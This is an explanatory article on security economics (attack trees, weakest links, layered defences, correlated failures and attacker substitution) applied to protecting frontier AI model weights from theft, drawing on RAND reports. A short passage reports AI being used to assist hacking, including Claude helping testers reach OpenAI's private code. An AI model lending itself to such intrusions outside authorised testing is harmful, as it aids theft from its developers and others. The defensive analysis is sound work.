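# Attacker substitution, weakest links and diminishing returns in layered security spending

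## Attack paths and the cost of theft

Security economics studies how attackers and defenders spend their resources, and how much protection a given sum buys. A thief who wants a particular thing can usually get it in several ways and will tend to pick the cheapest. That way is the weakest link, and it determines how secure the whole system is. If the defender closes it, the cost of theft rises only to that of the next cheapest way, because the attacker can switch. This switch is called attacker substitution, or displacement in criminology. Security spending has diminishing returns when each additional dollar raises the cost of theft by less than the one before.

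These ideas apply to houses, airports and payment cards as much as to computers. A newer case is an advanced AI company, whose most valuable possession is a file that a thief could copy.

### What a thief would get

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called model weights. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of data through the model on thousands of chips and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The finished weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

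*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive all end up in them. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By its figures, running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief who has the weights needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

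Spending has grown a great deal since those models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though a developer's computing bill generally covers serving customers as well as research. The final training run is a small part of what a model costs to develop, so a thief who takes the weights avoids paying for the failed experiments as well as the final run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at around $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs that produced released models.

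*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a second RAND report, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, contrasts stolen weights with stolen know-how. Weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability" in one model, while know-how helps the thief build later models. One model is enough for some thieves, since a criminal or a hostile state could run it without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked irreversibly, and cites models from Meta and Mistral.

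### Vectors, paths and layers

An attack vector is a technique such as phishing (tricking someone into handing over a password or running a malicious file), a software exploit or a bribe. RAND listed 38 vectors that could help someone steal weights, from password guessing to armed break-in and military takeover. Attackers have used the vast majority of them.

Very few attack vectors are enough on their own to steal the weights. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, real campaigns typically combine several. An attack path is the complete sequence of steps, from the first move until the attacker has the asset, and it costs more than any single step. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The attacker still has to get the cable into the right machine, move from there to the servers that hold the weights, and carry terabytes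 out of the building or across the network.

A layer is a control that an attacker on a given path must defeat in addition to the others on that path, so the same control can be a layer on one path and not on another. For example, a stranger with a stolen password must still get past a physical login key, but a bribed engineer already has one.

### Add the steps, then take the cheapest path

The cost of theft is what the cheapest complete path costs a given attacker, counting money, time and the risk of exposure. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, set out the arithmetic. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and the ways of reaching it as branches. Where the attacker must do several things, their costs add up. Where the attacker can choose between several things, only the cheapest counts. For an attacker *a*, with *s* standing for a step and *p* for a path:

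cost of path *p* = sum of cost(*s*, *a*) over every step *s* in *p*

cost of theft = minimum of cost(*p*, *a*) over every complete path *p*

Suppose an outside attacker has three paths to a developer's weights: tricking an engineer, exploiting software flaws, and bribing an insider. The figures in this example are invented.

| Path | Getting in | Reaching the weights | Copying them out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
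| Tricking an engineer | $0.05m | $0.05m | $0.1m | $0.2m |
| Software exploits | $0.85m | $0.05m | $0.1m | $1m |
| Bribing an insider | $2.9m | none | $0.1m | $3m |

The cost of theft is $0.2 million. The average of the three totals is $1.4 million, but none of the attacker's options costs that amount. Making bribery ten times as expensive would not help, since an attacker who can trick an engineer has no reason to bribe one. Schneier made the same point with PGP, an e-mail encryption program whose users worried about whether to choose a longer key. An attacker could read their mail more cheaply by recording the keystrokes of the passphrase than by breaking the key, and a longer key would not raise the cost of recording them.

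Schneier's tree for opening a safe also includes prices. The cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire someone to make threats for that amount instead.

Adding up the costs of the steps is a simplification, because steps can fail. If a phishing attempt costs $5,000 and works one time in ten, the attacker should expect to spend $50,000 to get in, so the sum should use $50,000. This calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does not make later ones harder. If a failure alerts the defender, the next attempt costs more or becomes impossible, and a single number per step is only a rough guide.

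### Whose cost?

The same defences can be much more expensive for one attacker to defeat than for another. A skilled intruder can spend their own time on work that someone else must pay for, which is why O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a short guide to attack trees, suggests costing the tree separately for each type of attacker. Attackers also differ in their attitudes to risk. Organised criminals will accept some chance of prison, as Schneier observed, while bored graduate students testing a system will usually not bribe or blackmail anyone, so an analysis of the students can usually ignore those branches of the tree.

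RAND reduced this variety to five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each tier describes an operation rather than an organisation, so one intelligence service may run operations at several tiers. The definitions below are the ones Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
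| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
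| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, on RAND's definition. OC5 operations are a handful.

At the invented prices, an amateur or a lone professional cannot afford any of the three paths. A criminal syndicate can afford to trick an engineer and can just afford the exploits. Bribery, at $3 million, needs an OC4 budget. This comparison uses the same prices for every attacker, but the insiders in OC3 would face lower ones. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but much more access. They pay nothing to get in and may pay nothing to reach the weights. That leaves only the $0.1 million cost of copying the weights out, which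 is perhaps lower for someone who knows how the company monitors its network.

By definition, each tier has all the capacities of the tiers below it, so the cost of theft in money and skill alone cannot rise as one moves up the table. It can rise when the risk of exposure is included, because a government that wants to avoid a diplomatic crisis may reject an easily detected method that a gang beyond the reach of the police would readily use.

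AI is also weakening the link between an attacker's headcount and capacity. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reported the company's assessment in September. The same month, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to help them reach OpenAI's private code. They did so during security testing, and the report concerns code rather than model weights. Still, where software does the work of skilled staff, a small team can attempt steps that the table reserves for a large one, so tiers defined by people and dollars will tend to underrate the small team.

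### A state's tools are already paid for

Analysts often estimate the cost of an attack by pricing its parts. In RAND's illustration, they might say that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run an attacker's code through the Chrome browser. RAND warns that this method overstates the cost for states, which routinely develop such capabilities, maintain them and can use them many times. Their decision depends on the marginal cost of one more operation, which is far below the full cost of developing the attack from scratch.

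In the example, $0.85 million of the $1 million for the exploit path goes on getting in, which involves finding or buying flaws and building tools around them. A state that already holds suitable exploits pays only the remaining $0.15 million. This brings its cost of theft below $0.2 million and makes software, rather than trickery, the cheapest path. A defender who estimated costs for a criminal gang would therefore get both the cost of theft and the weakest link wrong for this attacker.

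### Cost to break, and what it leaves out

Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist then at Harvard, gave the best-known formulation of the idea that software security can be measured by the cheapest successful attack. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Schechter did not present the measure as new. Cryptographers had long judged a cipher by what an adversary would have to spend on the best tools and techniques to defeat it, and Schneier's attack trees had already applied the reasoning to safes and e-mail. Schechter proposed it as a figure that software makers could measure and compete on.

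A company can measure the cost to break its product by offering a fixed reward for every new flaw reported and repairing each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward had good reason to claim it, so the cost to break is now at least the reward. If the company buys a working exploit for a rival's product, the cost to break that product is at most the price paid, since a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same amount. Schechter developed these ideas further in a 2004 doctoral thesis, which coined the term "market price of vulnerability", according to the Financial Cryptography blog post *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006). The post also gives a real price of $4,000 for an exploit of a Windows flaw that had caused widespread trouble that winter.

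This measure is too narrow for stolen weights because it covers only the price of flaws in a product, and an attacker may reach the weights without using one. For example, an attacker could corrupt a developer's staff, and the developer cannot reasonably invite the public to try this and report what it cost.

The yardstick also omits most of what an attacker weighs against the loot. A system that costs $1,000 to break can safely guard $100, Schechter suggested, but a footnote adds a condition: the adversary must be unable to spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), built that condition into a model of a thief who uses one unreported flaw against victim after victim. Write *L* for the loot, *f* for the chance that an attack fails, *c* for the chance of conviction, *F* for the punishment in dollars, and *d* for the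 chance that using the exploit reveals it and leads to a repair. Each theft then brings an expected profit of (1 − *f*)*L* − *cF*. The thief can continue until the exploit comes to light, on average after 1/*d* thefts, so the exploit is worth

value of the exploit = [(1 − *f*)*L* − *cF*] / *d*

If each use of an exploit has a one in ten chance of revealing the flaw, the exploit is worth ten thefts on average. Doubling the chance of discovery halves that value, even if the defender never catches a thief or stops a first attack. The cost of finding the flaw doesn't reflect this. Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, therefore distinguished the strength of a system, which is the cost of finding a flaw in it, from the risk to its owner. That risk also depends on how many adversaries there are, what they stand to gain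 and what they risk.

The cost of theft, as defined here, includes the risk of exposure, which can change which path is cheapest. The state that already has exploits is unlikely to see its hackers convicted, so *cF* is close to zero. But if its exploits are worth $2 million to it in other operations, and using them on the AI developer carries a one-in-ten chance of losing them, that risk adds $0.2 million to the cost of the path. The total is then $0.35 million, and tricking an engineer is again cheaper. Better detection can therefore raise the cost of theft without blocking any attack, as long as the attacker has something to lose from being detected.

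Unknown paths are harder to deal with because no one can put a price on them. Schneier conceded that whoever draws up an attack tree may always have forgotten an attack. RAND assumes that some vectors are still unknown to security experts, especially among those that states use, and many of the national security specialists it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Because the cost of theft is the cost of the cheapest path, adding a path to the list can lower it or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Even with accurate prices, then, a cost worked out from known paths is an upper limit on the true one. If the developer in the example has overlooked a fourth path that costs $0.1 million, its weights are half as well protected as it believes.

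## Weakest links and layers: how separate protections combine

Calculating the cost of theft means adding up the costs along each path, then taking the lowest total. Economists use similar arithmetic for protection that several people share. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for combining individual efforts into a shared result. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to computer systems, which depend on the work of many programmers and administrators.

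Suppose two people put in efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the chance that the system holds depends on their combined effort *F*. Varian illustrates each rule for combining efforts with the defences of a city.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ | One wall, whose strength depends on all the work that goes into it |
| Weakest link | *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂) | A wall of uneven height, which is only as good as its lowest point |
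| Best shot | *F* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters |

Many real systems mix the three.

The rule also affects how much people contribute. Suppose two neighbours own land beside a river. One has a house and would pay for a bank three metres high, while the other has only a field and would pay for one metre. If their work adds up, or under best shot, the house owner builds all three metres and the field owner builds nothing. But if each must build the stretch along their own land, the river comes in over the lower stretch, and the house owner gains nothing by building above one metre. So under the weakest-link rule, the person with the least to gain relative to their costs determines how safe everyone is.

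The outcome is worse still if the field owner builds only half a metre. The house owner then has no reason to build higher, and neither has a reason to change. Any equal height up to one metre is stable in this way. Varian treats the highest of these as the likely outcome, because both neighbours prefer it.

Varian concluded that adding people makes a system more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link. When people differ in how hard they find the work, a larger group is more likely to include both someone who finds it easy and someone who finds it hard. The first helps under total effort, where one person's work can protect everybody, and the second hurts under weakest link, where everybody must do their part.

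One advantage of the weakest-link rule is that shirkers lower their own protection along with everyone else's. Theory predicts the least free riding under this rule and the most under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in experiments where people contributed in turn.

### Two doors or two locks

The value of two protections can depend heavily on whether an attacker must defeat both or only one. Suppose a homeowner has two locks, one that would cost a burglar $100 to defeat, in tools, time and risk, and one that would cost $40. If the owner puts them on separate doors, the burglar can get in for $40. If the house has only one door and the owner puts both locks on it, the burglar must spend $140. Replacing the $100 lock with a $300 one would add $200 to the cost of entering the one-door house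 but nothing to the cost of entering the two-door house.

The two doors are alternative paths, and they combine by the minimum. The two locks are layers on one path, and their costs add up. The difference also appears in the chance of a break-in. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the chances that the burglar defeats each lock, and suppose for now that the two outcomes are independent:

two doors, one try at each: chance of entry = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)

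two locks on one door: chance of entry = *q*₁ × *q*₂

If each lock stops 90% of attempts, a burglar who tries every door gets into the house with one lock on each of its two doors 19% of the time, and into the house with both locks on a single door 1% of the time. An inventory of security equipment would list two locks for either house, so counting controls reveals little without knowing which paths they protect.

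Organisations often give attackers another way to reach their data without noticing. In one of RAND's examples, an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept copies of personal records on a laptop. Someone stole the laptop, and with it the records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. The protections around the department's main database could not prevent this. Similarly, RAND warns that a forgotten, less secure copy of model weights can defeat an otherwise comprehensive security system. Extra spending against software attacks does not make up for a gap in physical security or in the handling of staff.

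Whether a spare copy improves security depends on what the attacker wants. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) discusses the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find one another's addresses. Any one of them is meant to keep the service running on its own, so an attacker who wants to physically destroy the service must hit all 13, at close to 13 times the effort. But an attacker who wants to corrupt the data may need to get into only one server, if the damage then spreads to the rest. Extra copies of a secret file make theft easier, because a thief needs only one.

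Even for true layers, adding up the costs assumes that defeating one layer doesn't make the next cheaper to defeat. If the same set of picks opens both locks on the door, the burglar has to buy the picks and learn to use them only once. The total cost is closer to the $100 of the harder lock than to the full $140. In the extreme case it equals $100, and the layers combine by the best-shot rule. The same range applies to Littlewood and Strigini's servers. An attacker who must guess a different well-chosen password for each server faces many times the work of breaking into one, but if all the servers share a hidden flaw, getting into the others takes almost no extra work.

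### When layers fail together

Multiplying the chances has a similar weakness. Two layers that each stop 90% of attacks let 1% through only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini, who had studied the reliability of software, gave the general formula. For two layers A and B that miss shares *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ of all attacks:

share that both miss = *q*ₐ × *q*ᵦ + covariance

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when each layer is strong where the other is weak. The following cases use invented figures, with each layer missing 10% of attacks overall.

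| How the layers' failures are related | Covariance | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer stops everything the other misses | −1% | 0% |
| The failures are independent | 0 | 1% |
| Both layers are worse against skilled attackers | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| One stolen administrator's password opens both | 9% | 10% |

If four attacks in five are crude, and each of two layers misses 1% of those and 46% of the skilled remainder, then each layer misses 10% of attacks overall. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 1% of attacks will get past both layers. The actual figure is about 4.2%, because an attack that has passed the first layer is probably a skilled one. This happens even though, for any particular attack, the failure of one layer has no effect on the other. A shared password does more damage, since it makes the second layer useless when the first has failed. A common supplier,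 or a flaw in code that both layers use, can do the same.

Engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write different versions of the same program to make software safer. If each of two versions fails once in a thousand uses and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in a million. In experiments, however, failures were strongly correlated, and in some cases the covariance was far larger than the product of the individual failure rates. Systems with several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions, but the improvement was much smaller than it would have been with independent failures.

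Deliberate attacks raise the risk further, because the formula averages over the attacks that arrive, while a thief can choose which attack to make. In the table's third case, someone who always attacks skilfully gets past both layers about 21% of the time (46% of 46%). Someone who has the shared password always gets through. A defender who expects one determined thief should focus more on the attacks that both layers handle worst than on the average.

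Littlewood and Strigini described three ways to reduce the overlap. Designers can separate the layers so that they share as few causes of failure as possible. They can require different designs, in the hope that the flaws will differ too. Or they can use what Littlewood and Strigini called tailored diversity, choosing each layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

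A detector that is worse on its own can be the better purchase if it is tailored to catch what the existing one misses. Suppose half of all attacks are phishing and half are software exploits, and a company owns a detector that misses 18% of the phishing and 2% of the exploits, or 10% of attacks overall. Adding a second detector with the same miss rates would reduce the share of attacks that get past both to 1.6%. A detector that misses 2% of the phishing and 30% of the exploits is worse on its own, since it misses 16% overall, but adding it instead would reduce the share to 0.5%. (Both figures assume that the detectors fail independently within each type of attack.) A buyer needs results for each type of attack to make this choice, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that tests of detection systems often reported only averages.

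### What RAND means by independent layers

RAND built this concern into its recommendations. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers in the operational tier of the same number. RAND recommends two independent security layers at SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, four at SL4, and eight at SL5.

RAND calls a layer independent if the security team believes it would hold even if attackers had completely undermined all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they count the whole system as having failed. A real attacker must get through every layer on a path, so the effort adds up. The test instead judges the system by its weakest layer, so a strong layer cannot make up for a weak one. RAND requires independent layers because attackers at these levels will sometimes have a zero-day (a software flaw that the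 maker does not know about and so has not patched) or a method nobody has seen before, and one such surprise should not be enough to defeat the system.

The test would expose a layer that relies on another, such as a vault whose keys sit on the server it is supposed to back up. It may miss a flaw that two layers share. Two firewalls from one supplier could each pass while the other is switched off, and a single unknown bug could still open both. Littlewood and Strigini had criticised a similar definition, from a paper on encryption, under which two methods are independent if breaking one does not help in breaking the other. That definition accounts for failures spreading from one layer to the next but leaves out other reasons why both might fail.

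A simple extension of the arithmetic shows how much this matters as layers accumulate. Let *s* be the share of attacks that exploit something common to every layer, and let each layer miss a share *q* of the rest independently. With *n* layers:

share of attacks that get through = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ

If *s* is 1%, the results for a weaker and a stronger attacker are as follows.

| Layers | Attacker who beats each layer 10% of the time | Attacker who beats each layer 50% of the time |
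|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The last four layers add almost no protection against the weaker attacker. The remaining 1% comes from the shared cause, and the defender can reduce it only by removing that cause, for example by giving different administrators control of different layers. All eight layers are useful against the stronger attacker. This supports RAND's decision to ask for more layers against states, which have large stocks of zero-days, than against criminals.

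The numbers two, four and eight are a matter of judgement. RAND set its benchmarks by consulting experts rather than by a formula, and the experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### When the links are organisations

Protection often depends on several organisations that make their own decisions. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, extended Varian's analysis to groups of any size and gave each member two ways to spend money. Protection lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Self-insurance, such as keeping backups, lowers the damage if it does. A member who chooses protection *e* and self-insurance *s*, each between 0 and 1, can expect to end up with

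*M* − *pL*(1 − *s*)(1 − *H*) − *be* − *cs*

where *M* is the member's starting wealth, *p* the chance of an attack, *L* the possible loss, and *b* and *c* the prices of protection and self-insurance. *H* is the protection that the member actually gets, which depends on what everyone else does. The three rules from Hirshleifer and Varian give three versions of *H*: the average effort, the lowest or the highest.

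When *H* is the average, a member of a group of *N* receives only one *N*th of the benefit of their own protection, so they will protect themselves only if the expected loss, *pL*, is more than *N* times the price. When *H* is the highest effort, everyone wants somebody else to do the work, and there is no stable arrangement with protection unless the members coordinate.

Full protection can be stable when *H* is the lowest effort, but it is fragile. If each member has a 1% chance of dropping out, the chance that at least one does is about 10% in a group of ten, 63% in a group of 100 and 99% in a group of 500. A single dropout makes everyone else's protection worthless, so in a large group even a rumour can lead the others to stop paying for protection and rely on backups.

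Grossklags and colleagues added a rule called weakest target, in which the attacker hits only the least protected member. Each member then wants to be slightly better protected than the worst. If attacks on the worst always succeed, there is no stable outcome, and members usually spend more than is best for the group. A central planner would leave one machine undefended, ideally a decoy, and protect the others only slightly more. If protection can stop the attack and costs no more than self-insurance, full protection by everyone can be stable.

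Both the weakest-link and the weakest-target rules apply to AI companies. If a developer lets a customer run a model on the customer's own machines, both organisations hold the same weights, and a theft from either is a complete loss, as in the weakest-link game. RAND therefore asks, from SL3 upwards, that any supplier that might have access to sensitive material be as secure as the developer. Two rival developers with comparable models are closer to the weakest-target game, because a thief who would accept either model can rob the less protected company and leave the other alone. Self-insurance is of little use in either case, because a backup cannot retrieve a stolen copy.

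### A required minimum

A legal minimum is an obvious remedy when one careless member can undo everyone's work. Varian showed that making people pay for failures regardless of how careful they were does not, in general, produce the right effort under the weakest-link rule. A negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls short of it pays for the others' losses, can do so. The standard also helps the parties settle on a high level of protection rather than a low one, because each knows what to expect of the rest.

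Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, tested mandatory minimum spending on security in a simulation of ransomware, where attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The simulation had 5,000 defenders, 50 attackers and 200 insurers. They based the defenders' wealth on the revenues of the world's 1,000 largest companies and made the attackers a thousandth as rich. In each round, a defender invests in security, buys insurance or does neither, whichever minimises its expected loss. Each attacker then meets 100 random defenders and attacks those it expects to profit from, if it can afford the attempt. Attacks cost more against rich or well-protected victims. Security wears off unless the defender keeps paying for it. They set the effectiveness of security so that spending 1% of wealth, about the real-world average, stops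 28% of attacks.

Without a minimum, the defenders lost everything in all 100 runs. Most stopped investing early, and average protection fell almost to zero. With a 1% minimum, the defenders also lost everything, although most of the money now went on security rather than ransoms. The attackers survived on small, poorly protected victims for about 700 rounds, by which time the stronger defenders had spent their wealth.

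A 2% minimum stopped the attacks. By the tenth round the average defender could stop more than 70% of them, and the attackers, who had not had time to grow rich, could no longer afford to try. The defenders kept much of their wealth, and they spent less on security in total than under the 1% rule because the contest ended so quickly. Minimums of 3% to 5% also stopped the attacks but wasted money, and compulsory insurance made almost no difference.

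In Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation, a weakest-link effect emerged without being built in, because ransoms from weak defenders paid for later attacks on strong ones. No defender took this into account when deciding what to spend, so a crude rule did better than choices that were optimal for each defender alone. But those choices minimised only each defender's loss in the coming round, so some of the damage may have come from short-sightedness rather than a lack of coordination.

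A simulation like this can show how a result follows from its assumptions, but not whether 2% is the right figure for real companies. That number depends on the assumed relationship between spending and protection, which treats all security measures as one product. Hastings and Sethumadhavan say they put simplicity ahead of strict realism, and that the shape of the results matters more than the values. In most runs the defenders' wealth could only shrink. When the researchers let it grow by 1% or more per round, ransoms no longer held the defenders back, even though their protection fell to zero.

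The mechanism also depends on attackers funding new attacks with the proceeds of earlier ones. This describes ransomware gangs well, and it gives strong companies a reason to care about the security of weak ones. It fits a state stealing model weights much less well, because the state pays for the operation from its own budget and wouldn't run out of money if its earlier targets were better protected.

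## Attacker substitution: the argument and its premises

Attacker substitution, or displacement, is switching to another path, target or asset because a control has made the first choice more expensive. For example, a state that can't reach a model's weights one way can still spend its budget on another. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "threat shifting". Four kinds of substitution matter to an AI developer.

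| What the attacker changes | Example | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The path | Bribes an engineer because phishing no longer works | The same developer |
| The target | Robs a rival that has a comparable model | The rival |
| The asset | Steals the training methods, or trains a copy on the model's outputs | The same developer, perhaps to a lesser degree |
| The time | Waits until a trusted employee leaves or a guard is away | The same developer, later |

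If a thief switches to another path, the developer suffers the same loss, though the thief spends more. If the thief switches to another target, the harm falls on someone else, so a control can be a good purchase for one company and do nothing for the public. Delay also has some value, because a frontier model stolen a year later may no longer be at the frontier.

Substitution does not necessarily cancel the benefit of a control. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a project prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 more occur nearby, leaving 50 fewer overall. Criminologists call this benign displacement. Displacement is malign when offenders turn to something worse, as when the owner of Schneier's safe made bribery so expensive that threats became the cheapest attack. Prevention can also reduce crimes it was not aimed at, an effect called diffusion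 of benefits. A project against burglary of businesses, for example, may also reduce shoplifting.

### Escalation, deterrence and learning

An attacker who meets a new control may also keep to the same path and spend more, or give up. Giving up is deterrence. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, modelled both responses for an attacker with a single path. Each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, regardless of how earlier attempts went, and a break-in is worth *G*. An attacker who makes *y* attempts can expect a profit of

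*G*[1 − (1 − *s*)ʸ] − *cy*

and chooses the *y* that makes this largest. If the prize is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, their formula gives the following results. (Fractions of an attempt stand for smaller efforts.)

| Chance that each attempt works | Attempts worth making | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.9 | 93% |
| 24% | 3.7 | 63% |
| 12% | 1.9 | 22% |
| 9.5% or less | 0 | 0% |

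As the defences improve, the attacker first tries harder, then less hard, and finally stops. The chance of a break-in falls throughout, so an increase in attacks after a defender buys a control does not mean the control has failed. The attacker stops when *s* reaches 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*), which is roughly *c*/*G* when the prize is large, because an attempt then costs more than its expected gain.

Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to deter an attacker the "price of deterrence". It rises with the value of the prize. If the weights are worth a thousand times the cost of an attempt, the defender must reduce the success rate to about 0.1%. Their attacker has only one path, so the model leaves out substitution. When there are several paths, the defender must make every one unprofitable, because an attacker who gives up on one will otherwise move to another.

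Learning is harder to distinguish from substitution. In the invented example from the first section, tricking an engineer costs $0.2 million, software exploits cost $1 million and bribery costs $3 million. If the developer issues physical login keys and the attacker switches from trickery to exploits, the attacker has substituted and pays five times as much. But suppose the setback prompts the attacker to search for other paths, and they find one that costs $0.1 million. This is learning, because they would have used that path from the start if they had known about it.

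A well-informed attacker can never save money by substituting, so if an attack gets cheaper after a new control, the attacker has probably learned something or prices have changed. But defenders seldom see the attacker's costs. They see a change of method, which might be substitution, learning or a change the attacker would have made anyway. It might also be the work of a different attacker. Criminologists call this replacement rather than displacement when new offenders take over from those the police have arrested.

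### The argument

The case that closing one path achieves nothing rests on four premises:

1. The attacker cares about the asset and not the method.
2. The attacker knows the other paths and their costs.
3. Switching is cheap.
4. Another path lies within the attacker's budget.

If all four premises are true, closing one path doesn't prevent the theft as long as the attacker can afford another. A criminal syndicate with $1 million to spend would try trickery first and, if that path were closed, steal the same weights with exploits. If the developer closed the exploit path too, only bribery would remain, which costs $3 million. The syndicate couldn't afford that, but an intelligence agency with $10 million could and would still steal the weights.

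A control's value therefore depends on which paths the defender has already closed and on who is attacking, and it can range from useless to decisive from one attacker to the next. An attacker's budget here is limited by what they are willing to spend as well as by what they have, so even a rich attacker won't pay $3 million for something worth $2 million to them.

### Does the attacker want this asset?

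Many attackers want money and don't mind whose it is. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) points out that a criminal who goes after PayPal accounts isn't looking for any particular one. The criminal will take whichever accounts turn out to be open. If one user closes a path, this criminal moves on to other users instead of searching for that user's next weakness, so closing the path does protect the user.

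Some attackers care which method they use. Schneier's bored graduate students would not bribe anyone, so a developer could stop them by closing only the technical paths. Such scruples probably matter less as the prize grows. According to NIST, the benefit attackers expect can influence how much they shift and when.

### Why most weak links go untried

If attackers always found the weakest link, most people online would regularly have accounts hijacked. In a survey that Florêncio and Herley cite, 90% of users shared a password between accounts, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates of the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year were below 5%. About two billion people were online at the time, too many for each to have an attacker studying their habits and choosing the easiest way in.

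What attackers do instead is pick a method and try it on everyone they can reach. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the method works on user *i*, *G*ᵢ the gain if it does, *b* the chance that a bank or other provider blocks the fraud, and *C*(*N*) the cost of trying the method on *N* users. The attack pays only if

(1 − *b*) × (sum of *p*ᵢ*G*ᵢ over all *N* users) > *C*(*N*)

The left side depends on the sum of all users' precautions. For this kind of attacker, something closer to Varian's total-effort rule applies instead of the weakest-link rule. A few careless users do not make the attack profitable if the attacker must also pay to try it on all the careful ones.

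Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with a bank customer who uses their dog's name as a password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, 1% have their dog's name somewhere a program can find it, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. If the three are unrelated, the attack opens one account for every million people tried. With $100 in the account, that comes to a hundredth of a cent per person, so the attack is profitable only if researching each person costs less than that. The method is also easy to copy. If 100 attackers use it, they all get into the same accounts, and each can expect only a hundredth of the money.

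The attacker does not know the cheapest path into any one account, and finding it would cost too much. A careless user whose password is "abcdefg" becomes safer when everybody else chooses strong passwords, because guessing common ones is no longer profitable.

Attackers also ignore a workable path while an easier one is open. Researchers found a way to use a European bank card without knowing its PIN, but criminals had little reason to use it, since European shops also accepted American cards that lacked PIN protection. A lack of attacks on a path is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand attack once the defender closed the easier ones.

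This reasoning offers little reassurance to a single high-value target. An attacker who wants one company's weights compares methods by the resources each would require and what it would achieve against that company, then chooses the best, even if it would not work on average. Florêncio and Herley write that a defender who faces such an attacker can "afford to neglect no defense". The attacker might spend an afternoon learning the name of one engineer's dog, and this would be just as worthwhile if a million strangers had strong passwords.

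Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argued that putting effort into individual victims is worthwhile for an attacker only when value is visible and very concentrated, with a few targets worth a great deal and most worth little. Frontier model weights fit this description well, because only a few companies have them and those companies are well known.

Florêncio and Herley state that their model does not cover attackers who target one particular person, or the persistent, well-resourced groups usually associated with states. Even for ordinary users, their percentages are illustrative, and they did not measure attackers' costs. They show that the low rate of harm could be due to attacks being unprofitable, but not how much this contributes compared with other causes, such as banks' fraud checks.

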